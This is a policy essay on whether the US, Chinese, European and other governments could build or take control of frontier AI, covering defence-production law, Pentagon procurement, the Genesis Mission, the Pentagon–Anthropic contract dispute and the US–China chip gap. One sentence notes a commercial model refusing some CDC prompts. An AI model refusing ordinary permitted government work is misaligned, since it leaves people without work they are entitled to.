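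Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" to cover industries they favour. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would narrow Title I of the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so this limit might not stop a president determined to use Title I.

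Congress also tends to renew the Act for short periods, and it let the Act lapse in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies can't sign new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place orders under old ones.

Title III of the Act authorises loans, purchases and subsidies, which could pay for power plants or chip factories. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, about a quarter of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute for 2026. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion more for fiscal 2027, including large sums for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

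Emergency economic powers are more useful for blocking activity than for compelling it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals. That could cut a laboratory off from foreign investors or customers, and the threat of it might make a company more cooperative. But the Act does not let the president order an American company to train a model.

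An order could take effect within weeks if the company is willing, but an unwilling company could spend months or years fighting it in court, or comply slowly and without its best people.

### States with fewer legal limits

Britain's Parliament can change the law much faster than Congress. In April 2025, Parliament took one Saturday to pass a law that let ministers direct British Steel's operations while its Chinese owner kept the shares.

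China's government can apply more pressure without passing a law. The Cairo Review lists party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration and the allocation of computing power among the government's tools, and argues that these make formal seizure less necessary. A state like this can also stop researchers from leaving the country. It may still struggle to get their best work, and the Cairo Review says a nationalised Chinese laboratory could fall behind if its best people left or it became more bureaucratic. But coerced research can succeed. Around the Second World War, the Soviet Union made imprisoned engineers design aircraft. They included Andrei Tupolev and the future head of the Soviet space programme, Sergei Korolev.

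### Control without building

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government would probably never need a Manhattan Project for AI. They expected "soft nationalisation", in which the government adds controls one at a time as its security worries grow. It might start with reporting rules and resident inspectors, like those in nuclear power plants, and later require security clearances, permission for large training runs or seats on company boards. They saw full ownership as a last resort, because the industry had attracted more than $1 trillion in private investment and a takeover could destroy the competition that keeps American AI ahead.

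One reader objected that many ordinary industries already face contracts and inspections, and the reply was that "soft nationalisation" is indeed a poor name for the milder steps. The term is more useful for the strongest ones. A government that can approve each training run and demand a copy of the trained model has met both conditions for building AGI, whoever owns the company.

The Cairo Review predicts a similar path that starts with reporting, then moves to conditions on release, and later to classified development and secure facilities. It expects seizure only after these measures fail or a crisis occurs. Informal monitoring could be as simple as officials visiting each laboratory, asking to follow its progress, and mentioning the export laws that could apply if it refused.

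Events since 2024 fit this view better than Aschenbrenner's. A defence ministry that has access and a veto may never start its own project.

### Would a defence ministry run it?

The Pentagon has the largest budget, long experience of secret programmes, and bases with land and guards. Its secretary manages the Defense Production Act's fund. Some workshop participants pointed out that Congress is also more willing to pay for defence.

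Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, makes the case for the Energy Department. Its laboratories have three of the world's fastest supercomputers, nearly 80 years of practice in protecting nuclear secrets, and experts on the power supply that AI needs. It also funds a lot of civilian science, so researchers might be more willing to join it than a defence project. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. A defence project could face similar opposition and also lose foreign researchers.

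Congress moved the nuclear weapons programme from the Army to a civilian commission in 1946. The Energy Department's laboratories still design the warheads, and the armed forces deploy them. A similar division of work for AGI would let the Pentagon obtain the system without managing its researchers.

### Which routes benefit from a later date?

A later date would help a government laboratory most, because it has the most to build. It could also make nationalisation easier, because, as jhallard notes, laboratories are automating their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can collapse under pressure, but one with 15 executives and a largely automated research operation looks more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. If this continues, a government that waited could take over a working laboratory without losing what made it valuable.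 But the company might also be much richer by then, and harder to defeat in Congress or in court.

The set-up times in the table are rough estimates based on the cases above, and they exclude the training itself.

| Route | Time to set up | Effect of a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Five years or more | Much easier, if the companies slow down: there is time to win a budget, build and recruit |
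| Consortium | One to two years | Somewhat easier: officials can settle antitrust and ownership terms in advance |
| Single contractor | A few months | Little change: the Pentagon can already do this |
| Nationalisation | Weeks or months once Congress agrees | Easier if AI replaces key researchers, harder if companies gain wealth and influence |
| Legal compulsion | Weeks if the company cooperates, possibly years if it sues | Depends on whether Congress widens or narrows the Defense Production Act |

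## How close is the United States government to building its own frontier AI?

No American agency has announced a project to train a frontier model. The Pentagon buys its most capable AI from companies, the Energy Department is building an AI platform for scientists, and Congress has told the armed forces to study AGI. The government's public behaviour in 2026 makes a secret project unlikely, though still possible.

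### What the Pentagon buys

The July 2025 agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, according to Albon. Together they were worth at most $800 million, which is less than 2% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026 and below the billion dollars in one year that Campos uses as a test. Doug Matty, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described the plan as using "commercially available solutions".

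The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By mid-2026 it had 1.7 million users, a little over half of that group. Vincent reports that its versions of ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for sensitive but not classified data, and the military runs other copies of commercial models on its classified networks. ChatGPT Mil is mainly for documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division fit the platform into their work.

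Many people in the military use these models, but at least some Pentagon staff have worse AI at work than any member of the public can buy. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email. Access probably varies, since the task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents in July.

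Companies also adapt their models for the military. The best-documented case is Claude Gov, a version Anthropic made for national security users, which the Pentagon had used since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see. Claude Gov's terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Agencies have a practical reason to want such versions, since the commercial model refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts in 2025.

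Anthropic's security clearance for classified work took 18 months. Arranging a contract for a government-led project could therefore take a few months with a current supplier and much longer with a company that has never done classified work.

Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil are still purchases, since the companies decide what to train and when.

### Does any agency train its own large models?

The national laboratories have trained language models, but the ones they have described publicly are small. In 2023 Oak Ridge National Laboratory released FORGE, a family of models trained on scientific articles. The largest had 26 billion parameters and the training data contained 257 billion tokens, which implies that training used at most about 4 × 10²² FLOP. xAI used roughly 12,000 times as much for Grok 4. Oak Ridge has also run a trillion-parameter model on its Frontier supercomputer, but only long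 enough to measure training efficiency. Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT, another project for science, started with a model of about 7 billion parameters.

Even the nuclear weapons laboratories have turned to companies for general-purpose AI. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Under an arrangement like this, the government hosts the model but has no say over its training.

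DARPA is an unlikely builder, because it has no laboratories of its own and pays companies and universities to do its research. The defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also lists a provision on using publicly available models in classified settings. Both provisions are consistent with an intelligence community that expects to use models built by others, though neither rules out the NSA building its own.

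An intelligence agency could probably hide a machine as big as El Capitan, which is large enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so hardware alone does not rule out a secret AI programme. The law might not expose one either. Congress has told the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but the requirement leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still in research (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

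If several dozen leading researchers disappeared from the companies, that would be harder to hide. The government's conduct is also evidence against a secret frontier model. In 2026 officials were discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work while fighting the company in court. They would have had little reason to consider Mythos if the NSA already had a model as good.

### The Genesis Mission

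The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the government has to a national AI project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' data, supercomputers and expertise in one system, as ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* explains. The Energy Department must choose at least 20 scientific challenges, find the computing power and data for them, and show the system working on at least one. It must also train "scientific foundation models" (large models for scientific research) and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments.

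The order directs the Department of Energy to train AI models, but they are meant for science, and the department has spread the work widely. It received more than 5,000 proposals, the largest response in its history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a first-year total of 297 projects, covering energy, basic science and national security.

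*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) gives a figure of $5 billion for the programme. Even if the department spent all of that on computing in a single year, it would be a tenth of OpenAI's commitment for 2026. The mission's funding seems to be contentious. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, denied in November that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

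The computing power is more impressive. In October 2025 the department and Nvidia announced Solstice, a supercomputer for Argonne with 100,000 Blackwell chips. It would be equivalent to roughly 230,000 H100s, about five times El Capitan but only 15% of Colossus 2. A training run using all of Solstice at 40% of its peak speed could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, compared with more than two months on El Capitan.

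An AGI project would put most of its chips and its best people behind one general model and keep improving it. Genesis, whose goal Gil calls an "Internet of Science", divides its chips and people among about 300 teams, each with its own scientific problem. A model that predicts how a new alloy behaves doesn't need to write software or plan a military campaign, so the teams could all succeed without bringing AGI much closer.

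Genesis could still make a later AGI project easier. It gives the laboratories practice in training models on large clusters, and a president could order them to use Solstice for something else. But it has no organisation whose job is to build a general model, and no researchers who have built one.

In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, who led a student chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, calls Genesis a scientific platform and proposes adding a National AGI Consortium. Pham invokes the War Production Board of 1942, but would have companies, not the government, build AGI. Companies would also hold most of the seats on the consortium's board and match federal funding, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. The consortium would arrange electricity, shared computing and safety research, but Pham would prohibit it from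 developing AGI products of its own.

### The committee on AGI

Congress has required the Pentagon to think about AGI. Under Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, the defence secretary had to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the Pentagon's chief AI officer and its chief financial officer, so the committee is senior enough that it could redirect funding.

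The text of U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gives the committee several jobs:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from current models and agents to chips that imitate the brain
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against its use
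- work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it
- estimate the funding, staff and infrastructure that the Pentagon would need.

Nothing on the list requires the committee to plan for the Pentagon to build its own model. The law is about adopting AGI safely, which implies that someone else makes it. But the members could recommend building one, most naturally in their estimate of funding and staff.

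It isn't clear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up or held a first meeting, but the Pentagon does not have to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the plans within 60 days. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard questions for later.

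The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, which will probably be the first real evidence of what the committee has done. The committee expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it. Without an extension, the only body with a legal duty to prepare the Pentagon for AGI will have been gone for at least three years if AGI arrives after 2030.

The drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act that the House and Senate were considering in July 2026 also focused on using AI. They covered autonomous weapons, AI incident reporting, the use of agents at scale and competition among suppliers.

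### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

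On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

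Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the label imposed under one of them was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its terms is not the kind of risk the law covers.

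Both rulings remain in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

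Meanwhile, the Pentagon was moving its classified work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, the military's main AI system for intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier. Michael, who was not a neutral judge, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both.

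### Does dependence give the military a reason to build?

The appeals court's reasoning is a better argument for a government model than the original dispute. Anthropic told the court that it had no "kill switch" for Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The same is true of every other supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the problem is a company's control over training, the Pentagon can't solve it by changing companies and would have to control the training itself.

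The Pentagon has chosen to use several suppliers. Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading company can change from month to month. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the best models "from multiple vendors". The time saved is reason enough for this choice. The Pentagon needed a little over six months to replace Claude, while a government laboratory would probably need five years or more to match it.

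Having several suppliers would not help the military if they all refused the same request. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, so the objections are not confined to one company. But their employers have a lot to lose by refusing too. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label. If that threat makes other companies comply, the military has less need for a model of its own.

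Having several suppliers also would not help the government if companies stopped selling their best models. Anthropic reportedly has at least one unreleased model that is well ahead of its products. Officials would probably respond by demanding access to the internal models, which is much quicker than building a rival.

Overall, the dispute strengthened the case for more control over suppliers and only slightly strengthened the case for building.

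### The "super intelligence" order and the accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on what it now calls "super intelligence" and signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies. The administration uses the term for AI in general, although it suggests a project to build something beyond human ability. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's mission and programmes stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

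A new Super Intelligence Force, with Michael as one of its four leaders, is to carry out the accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. It may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. In June, the administration had also cut its request for early access to new models from 90 days in a draft order to a month, probably less than a government preparing to take charge of AGI would have requested.

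### How far is this from a government-led project?

No public agreement lets the United States government decide when a company starts or stops training a frontier model. The government has only partial possession of finished models. It can run some of them on its own machines, under terms the companies have agreed to.

A contract with a willing company could give the government control of the training and full possession of the model within months. The Pentagon has suppliers with clearances, secure networks on which to run a model, and an office that already buys from those suppliers. The contract would need a decision from the president or the defence secretary and a budget many times larger than those of the 2025 agreements. No such decision or budget has been announced, and the officials who would run the project are instead working to get more companies' products onto military networks.

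A government laboratory is much further away. The Energy Department will have useful hardware, but no agency has the mandate or the researchers. If Congress funded a laboratory in fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, and the work took five years, the laboratory would reach the frontier in late 2032 at the earliest, and only if the companies had slowed down. The median Metaculus forecast of February 2028 for the launch of a national AGI project therefore looks early for the United States, although a project in another country could also count. Unless there is an emergency, the government is more likely to spend the next two years buying AI and arguing with the companies over the terms.

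## Could China or other states lead if AGI comes later?

Campos and Ace were 85% confident that a later date would improve China's chances of leading. Four years later, China is the only country besides the United States with developers near the frontier. But the Chinese state would not necessarily control a Chinese lead. A private company could build AGI before any official decided to help it, and even if the government directed the work, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) might only be a customer.

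### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI moved in both directions during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In December, no Chinese model ranked in the top ten on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). That 18-point gap was up from 4 points in January.

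Part of the change probably comes from the test. Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight to questions it has not published, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and 55% to complex agent tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, because the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 costs about five times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and scores 15 points lower.

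CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in those tests than in DeepSeek's own report. CAISI is not neutral, but *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a similar figure of up to nine months in November. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, an eight-month lag amounts to about a sixfold difference.

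Chinese developers sometimes get closer than that. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. The American companies then released better models. China also has more strong developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens, compared with three in the United States. That would help if AGI needs a new method, since more groups would be looking for it, but it also divides a limited supply of chips among more developers.

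### The dispute over distillation

Some of this progress may depend on American models. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly sent millions of requests, spread them over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and used proxies to get around geographical restrictions. The agencies said that distillation was central to the companies' strategy. They thought Beijing encouraged it without directing it. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes them as saying it was done "likely with Chinese government awareness".

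China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, as CNA reported in *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence. The agencies did name the models they believe each company copied, 18 of them in Moonshot's case, but this does not prove that the copying took place. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by distillation.

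The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The timing of Kimi K3 supports the second view, at least for that model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's outputs could have shaped only the last few weeks of K3's training, though older American models could have contributed earlier.

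If American developers manage to block distillation, the Chinese lag over the following year will be better evidence of how much distillation matters than either government's statements. The widening gap in late 2026 is consistent with distillation mattering a lot, but a burst of strong American releases would also have widened it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had used answers from OpenAI's o1 to train a Chinese model, warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

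### Could China make enough chips?

Chips are probably the larger obstacle. Huxiu reports an estimate that a leading American developer has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. DeepSeek is not the best-equipped Chinese company, but all Chinese companies face American export controls.

A modern AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes Chinese access to both as severely constrained. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, is more optimistic about logic dies, calculating that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions a year for Huawei's Ascend AI chips if it made nothing else. HBM is scarcer. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making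 HBM in volume by November 2026, although Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a source it has not named.

Epoch AI calculates that the memory shortage would keep Huawei's output of computing power at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, an overall gap of about 200-fold. By 2028, growing Chinese production narrows the memory gap to 11-fold, but Nvidia's newer chips get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so the overall gap is still about 100-fold. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

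Forecasts for later years are much better for China. Goldman Sachs expects the shortfall in advanced chips to shrink from 92% of demand in 2025 to 34% in 2035, when factories would produce 410,000 wafers a month against demand for 619,000 (Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*). This assumes that the usable share of SMIC's advanced chips rises from 23% in 2026 to 50% in 2030. The research firm Bernstein is more optimistic and thinks supply of AI chips could exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to Wccftech.

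But these forecasts compare supply with Chinese demand, which could be far lower than American demand. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese AI chip market to reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese firms supplying 86% of it (Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*). That $67 billion is less than a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026, though their figure also covers buildings and power equipment. So China could become nearly self-sufficient in AI chips and still have a small fraction of American computing power.

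The largest uncertainty is over manufacturing equipment. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells and that export rules keep out of China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine in Shenzhen, which might make working chips between 2028 and 2030. ASML needed almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial chips. If the Chinese engineers need half as long, they will make commercial chips in the mid-2030s.

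### Why would a later date favour China?

More time would let Chinese chipmakers solve some of these problems, and China is already very good at building large things quickly. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than twice as much as the United States, and added over 400 GW of generating capacity, compared with about 50 GW in the United States. Much of the new capacity is solar and idle at night, but the difference is still large. Plentiful electricity also makes weaker chips more useful. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system that links 384 Ascend chips, does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's comparable rack but draws about four times the power.

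China's prospects depend at least as much on why AGI is late. If American developers ran out of electricity, China would gain more than any other country. It might also gain if a war or blockade stopped chip exports from Taiwan, because SMIC's factories are on the mainland and would make a much larger share of the chips still being produced. But a war could also damage those factories or cut them off from foreign parts and chemicals. If a financial crash made American investors stop funding AI, Beijing could keep paying for it.

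If none of this happens, a late date could leave China further behind. A Chinese developer would need to increase its computing power sixfold every year for nine years to close a 36-fold gap by the end of 2035 if the leader quadrupled its own each year. If the leader stopped expanding at the end of 2030 with the gap unchanged, the Chinese developer could catch up by the end of 2035 by growing slightly more than twofold a year. AI that speeds up research makes it even harder to catch a leader that keeps expanding.

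American policy could also help or hurt China over such a long period. In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules again.

### Does Beijing want to build AGI?

The Chinese government has not announced a central AGI project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate to reach it, and that the top leaders had not made it a national goal. Policy focused on getting AI into the wider economy through a programme called AI+. JPMorganChase similarly describes American strategy as concentrated on the frontier and Chinese strategy as increasingly centred on deployment.

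Others see the Chinese state increasingly mobilising behind AI since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. That month the state set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) AI investment fund. In April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI should draw on the "new whole-nation system", a phrase that recalls the state effort behind China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. According to press reports, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes the company as moving closer to the party-state.

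China also has state-backed laboratories. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city, is seeking a way to build AGI that relies less on huge amounts of data than language models do. Larger state-backed laboratories in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen train general models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was the largest model at the time. Private companies have since taken the lead, as they did in the United States.

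Beijing's spending suggests that it is mobilising for chips more than for AGI. The third phase of its main semiconductor fund, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), almost six times as much as the AI fund. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies, while the section on AI was mostly about adoption. Xi also asked for a focus on applications in his speech to the Politburo. So the sceptics have the better case for now. But a Chinese AGI project would need chips more than anything else, and if the government spent the next five years on them, it could start such a project in 2031 from a much stronger position.

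A state AGI project might still take a long time. China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, lost Soviet help in 1959 and tested the bomb in October 1964. An AGI project that began in January 2027 and took as long would finish in late 2036.

### What does the Chinese military build?

Like the Pentagon, the PLA mostly buys commercial models and adapts them. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, analysed thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents from the past three years. As far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. Military units have asked for DeepSeek-based systems to translate documents, analyse flight paths, coordinate unmanned vehicles and practise cyberattacks. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek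 and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025).

The companies that train these models are not the PLA's main AI contractors. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examined 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 15 organisations that won the most, 11 were state-owned firms or research institutions linked to defence. Much of their work is probably fitting existing models into military systems, which does not require training a large model.

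The models that Chinese military researchers train themselves are small and specialised. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a PLA unit that could not put classified material into foreign models. The unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Other researchers shrank image-recognition models to fit on drones. In May 2025, one PLA laboratory asked for just 16 H100 chips.

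A secret Chinese programme to build a frontier model would not show up in public tenders, but it would need many thousands of scarce chips and some of the best researchers at companies that are already short of both. Taking over a company's project would be easier, and Beijing has many ways to pressure a company it doesn't own. If the Chinese state gets AGI first, it will most likely be through DeepSeek, Alibaba or a successor.

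### Could Europe build a joint laboratory?

According to Negele and colleagues, Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, compared with roughly 75% in the United States, and its models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Its start-ups attracted 6% of the world's venture funding for AI. Europe pays more for electricity than the United States and loses many of its best researchers to American companies.

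The boldest proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European governments built together. In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is very large for a European research project, but its annual budget would be about a quarter of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. France, Germany and the European Commission have since announced a Frontier AI Initiative, though Negele and colleagues found it uncertain how the initiative would proceed in practice.

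The Commission also wants up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were Nvidia Blackwells, the five sites together would have about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

Negele and colleagues want the Commission's president to order an AGI Preparedness Report within months, before Europe builds any laboratory. It would be led by someone with the standing of Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped European economic policy. The report would set out which capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it has to control itself. Starting with the report seems sensible, since a laboratory founded on the wrong method would be an expensive mistake. A joint military project is unlikely because defence and intelligence remain national responsibilities.

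### What are other countries building?

Several smaller powers pay for models of their own. The table shows what they had announced by early 2026.

| Country | Programme | Public money | Model or computing power | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Sovereign foundation models | About $380 million | Largest model: 519 billion parameters | Science ministry, through companies |
| Japan | New domestic developer | About $6.4 billion over five years, planned | One trillion parameters, planned | Industry ministry, through companies |
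| India | IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years | About 38,000 chips, shared among many users | IT ministry, through companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon | Not published | 180 billion parameters (2023) | State research institute |
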